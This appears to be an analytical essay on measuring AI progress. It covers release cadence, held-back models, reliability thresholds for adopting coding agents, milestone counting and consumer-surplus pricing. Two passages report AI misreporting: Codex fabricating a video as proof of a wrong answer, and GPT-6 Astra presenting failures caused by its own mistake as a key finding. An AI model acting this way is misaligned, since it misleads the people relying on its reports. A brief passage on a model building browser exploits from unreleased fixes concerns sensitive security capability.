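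The danger is more concrete when developers use the previous model as the baseline for a safety decision. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and modify, it argued that they might slightly increase biological capabilities compared with other open models but did not substantially advance the frontier. Suppose a company allows any release that raises a risk by no more than 10% over what is already available. After ten such releases, the risk could be 2.6 times as high, even though each one passed the test. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline would prevent this.

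### Progress that really is incremental

Some observers have suspected OpenAI of releasing small improvements to avoid the reaction a large one would cause. A simpler explanation is that progress comes in small steps. Software companies commonly release frequent updates when they make frequent improvements, and an AI company that waited two years would lose customers to its rivals.

If a company's internal models improve steadily, frequent releases show that progress accurately, while rare ones make it look like a series of leaps. In that case, part of the shock of GPT-4 would have come from the 34-month gap after GPT-3. Frequent releases make a real jump look gradual only if the company spreads it out, for example by releasing a small or unfinished version of a much better model before the full one.

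The size of the steps also doesn't affect the slope of a trend line. In the example above, the models rise by 12 units a year whether we plot one every two years or one every two months. More frequent releases make the pace easier to estimate, because an error in any one point matters less. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before. The faster period includes the release of GPT-5 and most of the complaints about small steps.

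Frequent releases distort impressions and rankings more than measured rates. A league table shows how far apart today's models are, which depends on how often companies overtake one another. If scores rise by 12 units a year and a new record comes every month, the five best models span 4 units. If scores rise twice as fast and records come twice as often, they still span 4 units. A reader who looks only at the table would see the same close race in both cases.

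### Models that companies hold back

Delays between finishing a model and releasing it can distort even a well-fitted trend. For a company that improves at a constant rate,

progress the public sees = rate × (time elapsed − increase in the delay)

If the release delay is constant, the public sees an older level of ability, but the measured pace is correct. Suppose a company improves by 1 unit a month, and over a year its release delay grows from one month to five. The public sees 8 units of progress instead of 12. If the delay shrinks back to one month during the next year, the public sees 16 units, so progress appears to have doubled even though the company's pace never changed.

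Something similar happened with ChatGPT, which launched in November 2022 with GPT-3.5 when OpenAI already had a far more capable model, as Obsolete points out. OpenAI released that model, GPT-4, less than four months later. The time horizon rose from 36 seconds for GPT-3.5 to about five minutes for GPT-4, or three doublings, which would take 21 months at METR's long-run pace. People who used the two models one after the other got an exaggerated idea of how fast AI was advancing, which may have set the expectations that GPT-5 later failed to meet.

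Anthropic held back Mythos for longer. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said it withheld the model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a several-month lead.

Judged only by Anthropic's released models, progress appears to jump once, at Mythos. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models METR examined point to a steadier rise. If he is right, the pattern of releases made progress look more sudden than it was.

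The internal models don't rule out a jump altogether. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that the data also fit well with a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one, compared with METR's estimate of 1.9 times without a separate jump. The internal models may also not all be independent evidence. Two of them share dates with released models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points. dprkay takes this to mean that the internal and released models are different versions of the same pretrained models.

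The change in pace may be visible without any internal models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the writer argues that Anthropic's scores on the public ECI also began rising about twice as fast in late 2025. OpenAI's scores had sped up similarly in 2024, which suggests that Anthropic may have got its boost from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. But the public data are sparse, and the internal models extend the series by several months.

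### Longer comparisons and better dates

The simplest way to correct for small steps between releases is to compare models released about two years apart on the same tasks. At 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, such models differ by 28 points, far more than the usual error. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software, GPT-4 Turbo from late 2023 solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65%, according to Obsolete.

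The tasks need to cover a wide range of difficulty, so that the old model can do some of them and the new one can't do them all. Evaluators also need to test models while they are available. OpenAI removed its older models from ChatGPT without warning when it launched GPT-5, though it soon reversed the decision. With a fixed archive of tasks and answers, researchers could repeat the comparison every few months, each time using models released two years apart.

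Comparisons over long periods are slow to reveal a change of pace. Suppose progress doubles from 1 unit a month to 2. Three months later, the two-year gain has risen only from 24 units to 27. Researchers who want an early warning still have to fit a trend to recent models, even though that trend has larger errors.

It helps to record both when a company finished a model and when it released it. Anthropic's trend before Mythos rose by 13.6 points a year, or 2.3 points every two months. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend line when it was announced in April. If we moved only this model's date, it would be about 8 points above the line in February, when Anthropic began holding it back, and about 3.5 points above it in June. A fair comparison would use completion dates for the earlier models too, so the size of the jump should change only if the delay for Mythos Preview was unusually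 long.

Outsiders rarely know when a model finished training. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic acknowledged, in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, that observers struggle to judge the pace of progress because most of the research happens inside the companies. Even METR's public report gives only approximate dates for some models. According to The Indian Express, a model codenamed Model 3 finished training in August or September 2026, and Model 4 in September or October. Readers can't tell whether the two finished a few weeks apart or almost three months apart, so any estimate of the pace between them could be far off.

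## How a small gain in score can make a new use possible

A model that is only slightly better than the last one can change how people work. Handing a job to AI saves time only if the model succeeds often enough to make up for the time its user spends checking the work and redoing the failures. If the last model fell just short of that success rate, a small improvement can make the new one worth using.

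### The cost of checking

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. Checking the AI's attempt takes 15 minutes, and if the attempt failed, the user does the whole task by hand. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average time in minutes is

15 + (1 − p) × 60

This is less than 60 only if p is above 15/60, or 25%. If checking takes 40 minutes, p has to be above 40/60, or 67%. In general, the threshold is the checking time divided by the time the task takes by hand.

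| Success rate | Average time with a 15-minute check | Average time with a 40-minute check |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 63 min | 88 min |
| 30% | 57 min | 82 min |
| 64% | 37 min | 62 min |
| 70% | 33 min | 58 min |
| 90% | 21 min | 46 min |
| 100% | 15 min | 40 min |

When a model's success rate rises from 64% to 70%, a user who needs 40 minutes to check its work goes from losing about two minutes per task to saving two, and so has a reason to start using it. But each extra point of reliability saves 0.6 minutes both below and above the break-even point. Only the decision to use the model changes abruptly, so a sudden rise in the number of users doesn't show that the benefit rose suddenly.

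Whether many people switch at once depends on how similar their thresholds are. If 600 users have thresholds spread evenly between 30% and 90%, a rise in score from 64% to 70% leads 60 of them to switch. If half of them instead have thresholds between 65% and 69%, the same rise leads at least 300 to switch.

Further gains may then add little. Going from 90% to 95% saves three minutes out of 21, and even a perfect model's work would still take 15 minutes to check. Casual chatbot use can reach a similar limit. Mowshowitz's *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* points out that simple questions often have a correct answer, which a smarter model has little room to improve on.

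The next large change comes when the user can stop checking. Suppose an unnoticed failure takes ten hours to fix. If p is the chance of success, skipping the check loses (1 − p) × 600 minutes on average, so skipping it saves time once p is above about 97%. A rise from 96% to 98% therefore changes what the user should do, while a larger rise from 90% to 95% does not.

When an attempt fails, people often ask the AI to try again instead of doing the task themselves. If attempts are independent and the user spends time only on checking, success takes 1/p attempts on average, or 15/p minutes of checking. This is also below 60 minutes only when p is above 25%. Real attempts are not independent, and Second Thoughts' *45 Thoughts About Agents* warns that users can spend longer giving feedback than doing the work themselves would have taken. It recommends giving the agent an explicit definition of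 success and a way to check its own results. If that cuts the user's checking time from 40 minutes to 15, the threshold falls from 67% to 25% without any change to the model.

### The last missing part

Weakness in one ability can prevent a model from doing a job that needs several. Suppose a good computer game needs programming, graphics and game design, and a model does these well enough on 95%, 90% and 20% of attempts. If the three are independent, the model succeeds at all of them 17% of the time. Improving the programming to 99% raises this to only 18%, but improving the design to 60% raises it to 51%. The improvement in design would add just four points to an index that gives equal weight to ten abilities.

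Something like this may have happened with games in October 2026. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) says in *The October inflection point for vibe game development* that models had long been able to make things that looked like games, but not games that were fun to play. He told Claude Opus 5.5 to make one of his games a lot more fun, and it did. Within a few weeks he had made four games that he enjoyed, without looking at any of the code. Opus 5.5 was also better at 3D modelling and music, so better game design may not have been the only improvement that mattered.

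### Coding agents in late 2025

Coding agents are the best-known case of a small gain with large practical effects. These programs let a model read a project's files, edit them and run the code until it works. Anthropic launched its agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and OpenAI has one called Codex.

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a former researcher at OpenAI and Tesla, said AI agents "just don't work". According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November and left about 80% to agents in December. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24, and OpenAI released several new models around the same time. Willison collected similar statements on his weblog, and the dates below are those of his posts.

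| Posted | Developer | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| December 27, 2025 | Boris Cherny, creator of Claude Code | In thirty days, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 wrote every line of 259 sets of changes that he submitted |
| January 4, 2026 | Simon Willison | Since November, agents could solve much harder coding problems |
| January 30 | Chris Ashworth, who makes theatre software | After two years of finding the tools useless, he tried them again and was astonished |
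| February 18 | Paul Ford, former head of a software firm | Since November, an agent could work for an hour and produce a whole website or app |
| February 26 | Andrej Karpathy | Agents basically didn't work before December and basically did afterwards |
| February 27 | Max Woolf, a sceptic about coding agents | Opus 4.5 and later models were ten times better than those from a few months earlier |

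Willison's explanation a year later, in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026), fits the checking model. He had to correct Claude Code so often that it was not clearly faster, so he did not use it every day. Opus 4.5 was the first model whose results in Claude Code were generally right.

Use grew quickly, and by February 2026 Claude Code was writing about 4% of all commits (saved changes to code) on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to METR. Todd calculates that Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of that year, an annualised growth rate of 81-fold, though this revenue includes much besides coding.

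Test scores moved far less. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 77.2% and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 77.9%. *Agents Write Code Faster, Cheaper* reports that the best agents of 2025 scored just over 80%. On Epoch AI's index, Opus 4.5 scored below Gemini 3 Pro. Todd found that even its successor, Opus 4.6, was within the margin of error of METR's trend for the 50% time horizon, and on or slightly below the trend for the 80% horizon. METR later concluded that Anthropic's scores had been rising faster since October 2025, but nobody could have known this from Opus 4.5 alone.

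### METR's measurements of productivity

METR ran a randomised trial from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced developers, who worked on large open-source projects they had known for years. Each developer listed real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Davison reports in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the developers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI, so a one-hour job took about 71 minutes. The confidence interval was 2% to 39% longer.

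METR began a second trial in August 2025, covering more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they no longer trust this method.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
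| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both intervals in the second trial are consistent with AI having no effect. But METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because developers withheld the tasks AI helped with most. In surveys, 30 to 50% of them said they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Others declined to take part, though METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably deterred some of them.

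Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for three of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 15%. If the developer submits only the seven tasks that AI doesn't speed up to the trial, the measured saving is zero.

Agents also made time harder to measure, because developers worked on other things while an agent ran. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The result supports METR's concern about missing tasks, although it can't show how much time AI would have saved on those tasks.

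Surveys avoid the problem of missing tasks but rely on people's impressions. METR (2026) questioned 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent said that AI had made their work twice as valuable in March 2026, compared with 1.3 times a year earlier. The reported gain in speed was larger, about threefold.

Speed and value differ because people use AI for work they wouldn't otherwise have done. If an agent takes one hour to build a chart that would have taken the user ten, the user is ten times as fast at that job. But if the chart is worth no more than an hour of the user's ordinary work, the user has produced no more value than before. The figures for value may also be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had given very high answers. It could see the finished work of two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people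 METR emailed replied, and its own staff reported the smallest gains of any group.

### From code to finished software

Data from companies and public projects suggest that checking takes up much of the time that agents save. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, which let them compare firms that already had the tools with firms that did not yet. Agents raised coding productivity, but output rose by less than that because reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. Colleagues may have to check the result as well as the developer who handed over the task. If an agent saves its user 45 minutes but adds 30 minutes to a colleague's review, the team saves only 15.

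A study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers by researchers at MIT and Wharton found an even wider gap. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports that agents working alongside developers increased lines of code by 741%, proposed changes by 65% and software releases by 20%. Releases are a crude measure too, since one may contain anything from a single fix to a year's work. But the figures are a good reason to be wary of adoption data based on the amount of code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that this caution applies to its own engineers, who were producing eight times as many lines a day by the second quarter of 2026.

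### Explaining the change

The new models may have crossed a threshold of reliability. That would explain why developers who had tried and rejected earlier agents changed their minds within a few weeks, and why users of both Claude Code and Codex noticed an improvement. METR's time horizons offer mixed support for this explanation, because Opus 4.5 improved on GPT-5 much more at 50% reliability than at 80%. The gain would therefore have mattered most to users who needed less reliability.

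Users differed in how capable agents had to be before they were useful. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking Codex in mid-2025 to find the change that had caused a bug. Codex named several wrong changes and fabricated a video as proof before finding the right one, but Luu still considered the exercise a huge time saver. He was using agents heavily before Opus 4.5 came out, so Karpathy's claim that they basically didn't work before December is too strong.

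Another explanation is that products and habits changed to make better use of abilities that models already had. Interconnects' *Claude Code Hits Different* agrees that agents crossed a threshold with Opus 4.5, but notes that Claude Code seemed to improve weeks after the model's release. It suggests the cause was a small change to the product, which Anthropic sometimes updated several times a day. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, adds that the Christmas break gave busy people time to try the new models. Opus 4.5 also cost a third as much as its predecessor, according to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, so some users may have switched to a better model that they could now afford.

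Users may also overrate the change. Developers in METR's first trial misjudged the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points, even though they had just done the work. In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, Willison (2026) admits that he got carried away over the holidays and has since quietly retired quite a few of the projects he started. Cherny was promoting his own product. Willison's collection of statements is also a biased sample, because he filed them under a label for the November turning point, and developers who noticed nothing had little reason to write about it.

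Growing revenue and developers' refusal to work without AI show that people value the tools, but they don't show that the tools make people faster. One developer told METR that working without AI was like walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. People will pay for a taxi because they'd rather sit than walk, even if traffic makes the trip no faster.

To distinguish these explanations, researchers could give developers the September 2025 and January 2026 versions of Claude Code, each running either Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, and assign the same tasks without revealing which model was in use. Opus 4.5 should do clearly better in both versions if the model was responsible, while the January version should do better with both models if the product was. If developers thought they were much faster but measured times and independent reviews showed otherwise, they were overrating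 the change. Including both experienced users and beginners would show how much depended on habit.

Anthropic could also check its existing records to see whether the share of code that users kept without editing rose on the day Opus 4.5 came out, after a later update, or only over the holidays. METR has published the data from its second trial, so if the records include dates, anyone can compare tasks from before and after November 24, though the errors would be large.

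For now, the most plausible account is that Opus 4.5 and its competitors crossed a threshold for many programmers, while better products and a quiet fortnight influenced when they noticed. The returning developers' results shifted from slower to faster, which is consistent with this. The evidence for how much they gained is much weaker. Even if the model improved tenfold, as Woolf described, the amount of finished work may have increased by much less.

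### Whether smaller gains now bring larger benefits

Mowshowitz quotes a commentator, Simeon, who extends this argument to AI as a whole. Simeon thinks the advances from GPT-2 to GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 got smaller each time, while the gains in usefulness got larger. He argues that most uses depend on handling rare cases and on "9s of reliability", meaning the steps from 90% to 99% to 99.9%. Many uses depend on the same few improvements, so one improvement can make all of them possible.

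Suppose a model has 100 possible uses, each with a minimum success rate. The minimum is below 50% for five uses, between 50% and 80% for 15, between 80% and 95% for 50, and above 95% for the other 30. Going from zero to 50% makes five uses possible. The next 30 points add 15 uses and the 15 points after that add 50, so each smaller gain in score adds more uses than the larger gain before it.

The example works only because most of the uses in it have high thresholds, and nobody has counted real uses in this way. If most thresholds were low, each of the same three gains would open fewer new uses than the one before. Gains could also start to open fewer uses once models had passed the level where most thresholds lie.

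The claim that raw gains have shrunk is also doubtful, because it assumes a scale on which equal differences in score mean equal differences in ability. Measured in doublings of METR's time horizon, the step to GPT-5 was almost as large as the step to GPT-4. Dean Ball, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, thinks frontier models improved more in both performance and usefulness between April 2024 and April 2025 than they did from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

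Benefits can also grow for reasons unrelated to thresholds, as prices fall, companies build better products and people learn to use them. In his newsletter *Joy & Curiosity #105*, the programmer Thorsten Ball describes people in November 2026 who had hardly tried the latest models and had concluded that agents couldn't write code. If they start using agents next year, the benefits of AI will grow even if models don't improve.

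Thresholds are also easy to invent afterwards. People can explain a small gain in score that has a large effect by saying it crossed a threshold, and if a large gain has no effect, they can say some other part is still missing. To test the idea, researchers could ask companies in advance what success rate they would need before handing a particular job to a model, and how long they expect checking its work to take. They could then measure each new model on that job and see whether the companies start using one once it passes the success rate they named.

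## Counting and pricing functions that did not exist before

A company can set a milestone by naming in advance the success rate at which it would hand a job to a model. With a long list of these milestones, people can count how many new functions arrive in each period, even if those functions barely change a benchmark score. But counting gives every function equal weight, so to compare their importance, economists would ask what users would give up to have each one.

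### What makes a milestone usable

The claim "AI can do bookkeeping" is too vague to count, because two people who agree about what a model did can still disagree about whether it qualifies. A usable version might be "By June 30, 2027, a publicly available model prepares the yearly accounts of 20 randomly chosen small firms, and an independent accountant accepts at least 18 of them without corrections." This version has a date and a test that outsiders can run, covers work that people already pay for, and was written before any model had passed.

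Testing on 20 firms makes it less likely that a model passes by luck. A model that succeeds for 70% of firms would get 18 or more of the 20 right only about 3.5% of the time. A milestone that requires only one success lacks this protection. If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts and its developer makes 300 attempts, it has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, but no firm could rely on it for its accounts.

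Models can reach milestones unconnected to real work in ways that mean little. *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, published in 1984, is a book of prose and verse by a program called Racter. It would have met the milestone "a computer writes a published book", although its main attraction was that a computer had written it. Games raise a milder version of the problem. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the best models had gone in six months from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. The result is reliable and checkable, but few people need a program to play the game for them.

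Counting milestones measures progress only if the milestones are chosen in advance. If someone lists the ten most striking firsts of each year afterwards, the count will be ten every year, however much AI has progressed.

The wording of a milestone also has to settle borderline cases before they come up. "AI contributes a central idea to the training of its successor", for example, needs a rule about ideas that people and AI develop together. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, one pretraining researcher credited the company's coding agent, Codex, with key insights. Another had the main idea without help, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Without a rule about shared ideas, people could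 date this milestone to November 2026 or say that it is still to come.

### How much a count can show

Small counts vary a lot by chance, so a rise from four milestones one year to eight the next may not mean that progress sped up. If the pace were constant, the later year would get at least eight of the twelve about 19% of the time. For a rise from 20 to 40, the later year would get at least 40 of the 60 less than 1% of the time. Both figures assume that milestones arrive independently, but they often don't, since one improvement in programming ability could let models reach five at once.

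Whoever writes the list also decides how many milestones are just beyond what current models can do. If most of them are, next year's count will be high and the following year's low, even if models improve steadily. Benchmark writers face the same difficulty when they choose how hard to make their questions.

### A famous proof and a cluttered chart

Epoch AI has built a short list of this kind from its own work, including designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. Its staff grade the results by hand against the standard they expect of a colleague. Anson Ho, one of its researchers, had earlier tried to hand over his own tasks to AI. It failed all of them, though he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

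*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a round in October with six models and 11 tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the requirements it met may have been the easy ones. When Fable 5.1 was asked for a chart in Epoch's style, it included so much that the chart no longer communicated anything. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low in a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

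The November round included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although they score about the same on Epoch AI's index. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre, so a company that would have hired a contractor for that job could count a new function, even though Epoch AI counted none.

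If the two rounds are comparable, Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than Fable 5.1. According to Epoch AI, it also scored a record 174 on the index, up from Fable 5.1's 166. The number of tasks on the list that a model could take over stayed at zero. With so few items, the count can stay at zero even as models improve, the same floor effect that benchmarks have.

Part of that zero comes from how Epoch AI chose the tasks. Its staff had removed one, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates this step in its daily work. Removing the task makes sense in a test of what AI still can't do, but a count of new functions has to include it. If evaluators always drop the tasks that models master, the number mastered will stay at zero.

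Scores have risen on the Remote Labor Index, a larger collection of real freelance projects such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps. Human judges compare each result with what a paid professional delivered. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out, and that Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%. A reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article gives the number of projects as 240, which would mean a rise from 6 projects to 38. The newer models also had better software around them, so the count measures new functions more directly than new abilities of the models.

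The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, was proved with the help of AI that same November. This milestone had been chosen well in advance. David Hilbert put the problem on his list for the twentieth century in 1900, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution in 2000. It seems strange that AI could help prove it in a month when no model could draft an article to Epoch AI's satisfaction.

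One reason is that models do best when they can check their results, as METR's November tests also suggested. The LessWrong post *benchmarking real work* calls this common lore, supported by results in mathematics, and adds that models seem to do worse on work that people grade by hand. GPT-6 Astra had no such check in its pilot experiment, so it had no indication that the missing answers came from its own mistake.

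A theorem also needs to be proved only once. A low success rate makes a model useless for bookkeeping, but in mathematics the failed attempts use up only computing time. Epoch AI, by contrast, needs a good chart every time it publishes one. It also counts a task as failed if the model misses any requirement, so a model can meet most of the requirements on average and still fail every task.

The two results also come from different ways of choosing problems. The proof is one of the best things AI has done across all of mathematics, while Epoch AI took an ordinary sample of its office work. So the proof is strong evidence of a new ability but weak evidence about how much work people can hand over. The reverse is true of the basic charts, which are not a breakthrough but changed what Epoch AI's staff do each day.

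Researchers can judge more carefully whether an AI has done something for the first time by studying a few long attempts in detail. AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* gives the example of Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, who used Claude agents to build a compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run) that could compile the Linux kernel. Evaluators of such projects read the agents' logs and often have to step in. They can't estimate a success rate from so few attempts, but they can see where people helped and whether a failure came from something incidental, such as a website's CAPTCHA.

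### The economists' problem of new goods

Economists had a similar problem measuring the cost of living. A consumer price index tracks the prices of a basket of products. Statisticians can add a new product only after it goes on sale, so the index includes later changes in its price but not the benefit to consumers of being able to buy it at all.

In a hypothetical market, five customers would pay at most $50, $40, $30, $20 and $10 a month for a new service. It goes on sale at $20, and four of them buy it. Their consumer surplus, the difference between the most they would have paid and what they do pay, is 30 + 20 + 10 + 0, or $60 a month. A year later the price falls to $10. The four existing customers each save $10 and the fifth starts buying, so the surplus rises to $100. The price index counts the $40 gain from the price cut but omits the $60 gain from the service's introduction.

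In 1940 the economist John Hicks suggested a way to fill the gap. For the period before the product existed, statisticians should use its reservation price, the price that would just have reduced demand to zero. In the example this is $50, so the arrival of the service counts as a price cut from $50 to $20. When demand falls in a straight line as the price rises,

consumer surplus = ½ × (reservation price − actual price) × quantity sold

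With four customers, this gives ½ × 30 × 4, or $60, as before.

Economists can't observe the reservation price, because nobody sells a product at a price at which it has no buyers. They have to estimate it from how sales respond to the prices shops do charge. Hausman's *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition* did this for Apple Cinnamon Cheerios, a breakfast cereal that General Mills introduced in 1989, and estimated a reservation price about twice the actual price. If the demand curve were a straight line, the buyers' gain would equal half of what they spent on the cereal.

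Hausman calculated that the price index for cereal might be about 25% too high because it neglected new brands. Allowing for imperfect competition reduced the estimated gain to consumers from new brands to 85% of its original size, and the index was then 20% too high. That is still a large error for a product with so many close substitutes. A function with no substitute could be worth far more, but the estimate would be less certain because the reservation price would be further from any price that people have paid.

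The method works in reverse when a product disappears. *Estimating the Benefits and Costs of New and Disappearing Products* covers both cases, using sales of frozen juice. AI companies often withdraw old models when they release new ones. The users who petitioned for GPT-4o's return had lost something they valued, even though the best available models had improved.

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, priced what products do for people. He measured the price of light instead of the prices of candles, lamps and bulbs. He estimated that a thousand lumen-hours, a little over an hour's light from an old 60-watt bulb, cost about 40 cents in 1800 and about a tenth of a cent in 1992. He concluded that conventional price indexes overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600, largely because they missed the improvement each time a better kind of lamp replaced an older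 one.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) do much the same for AI. They track the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks and find that it falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice science exam, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for about 0.04 cents a question.

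The price of a given score falls fastest at first, by 75-fold a year, and two years later by 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a level of performance that nobody else offers. But their series for each score begins only when a model first reaches it, so for a function that did not exist before, the series leaves out the gain from its arrival, as the consumer price index does. Nordhaus could compare an electric bulb with a candle because people had always had some way to light a room.

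A commenter on the article objects that the price of a benchmark score leaves out retries and a person's approval, which are part of the price of finished work. If a job takes $3 of computing and $12 of a person's time for checking, a 13-fold fall in the price of computing reduces the total from $15 to $12.23, or by 18%.

### What customers pay for AI

Revenue is the easiest evidence to get of what people will pay. Todd calls it his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game, since a company that pays more for AI is probably getting something more useful. But revenue can fall while users' gains rise. If a competitor forces the price in the five-customer market down from $20 to $5, all five people buy the service. Revenue falls from $80 to $25 a month, while consumer surplus rises from $60 to $125.

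Subsidies distort revenue the other way. If a company charges $20 for a service that costs it $35 to run, some customers who would not pay $35 will buy it, and investors cover the difference. Nils Lehr, another commenter on Roodman and Bye's article, suspects that AI prices would have fallen much less steeply if they had covered the companies' losses.

Valuing AI's work at what a person would have charged will usually overstate the value of newly enabled functions, because they consist mostly of jobs that nobody bought at that price. Todd says that Claude Code and a related Anthropic product can do a coding task for 30 cents that would cost $30 from a human. A customer who would otherwise have paid the $30 saves $29.70. But a customer who wants the job only now that it costs 30 cents must value it at between 30 cents and $30. If such customers' valuations are spread evenly over that range,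 their average gain is half as large, $14.85.

The cost of renting the chips that run the models is another clue. Todd argues that it should rise towards the value of the extra work that one more chip makes possible. Rents had been falling by around 30% a year, then rose by 30% in about four months in early 2026. More valuable models could explain the rise, but so could a shortage of chips.

### What OpenAI's researchers would give up

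OpenAI's staff don't pay for the agents they use, so the company asked 101 research staff what else they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount.

It would be wrong to conclude that agents do 40% of the work. Someone who would give up 40% of a team's people may simply think that the team has too little compute to keep them all productive. A common formula in economics allows for this by letting output depend on both:

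output = A × L^a × C^(1 − a)

L is the number of staff and C the amount of compute, each as a share of the usual level. The exponent a is the weight of staff in output, and A is the factor by which agents raise output. If the median answers mark the point of indifference, then A × 0.6^a and A × 0.7^(1 − a) must both equal 1, the output of a full team without agents. Solving these equations gives a ≈ 0.41 and A ≈ 1.23, so agents would be raising output by about 23%. The formula is an assumption, and three months is too short for a team to reorganise itself, but the calculation shows that a striking answer can be consistent with a moderate gain.

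The survey also compared having agents with having none, so it can't show when they improved. To find that out, OpenAI would have to ask the same people every few months what they would trade to keep the latest agents instead of the previous ones. Infobae reports on a smaller poll that came closer to this, in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024.

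At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, up 62% from September, and the heaviest-using tenth used at least $23,000. But the researchers don't pay for the agents, so they have reason to keep using them until another hour is worth almost nothing to them. These amounts may therefore be well above what the work was worth.

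### Whose money, and whose harm

OpenAI's researchers are unusually likely to value coding agents because they work on software, know the tools well and get them free. Asking a wider group would help, but willingness to pay also depends on how much money people have. If a student would pay at most $5 for a tutor because she has only $10 to spare, and a trader would pay $500 for a slightly faster news summary, the price method gives the trader's function a hundred times the weight. That weighting is a poor measure of how much AI has changed people's lives, though companies can reasonably use it to decide what to build.

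Some of the most important functions have hardly any market. Anyone could use a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without paying, and the million-dollar prize for one reflects what a foundation chose to offer more than what the theorem is worth.

The price of a dangerous function can be misleading. Epoch AI tested GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, on the browser Firefox, which has over 200 million users. The model used security fixes that had not yet reached those users to find the flaws being repaired, and built working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each. If criminals bought this service, a measure based on price would count their payments as a benefit. A better measure is what the potential victims would pay to prevent the attacks. Even at ten cents each, 200 million users would pay $20 million, compared with about $6,000 for all six attacks.

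### Flat scores and one important function

In a hypothetical half-year, a model passes the bookkeeping milestone while scores hardly move. Two million small firms start paying $300 a year for the service. Demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, and no firm would pay more than $1,500. In a normal half-year, models reach three milestones, which together bring in $300 million a year and give users a surplus of $600 million.

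| Measure | Half-year with bookkeeping | Normal half-year |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the capability index | 0.5 points | 7 points |
| Milestones reached, if bookkeeping is on the list | 1 | 3 |
| Milestones reached, if it is not | 0 | 3 |
| Yearly revenue from the new functions | $600 million | $300 million |
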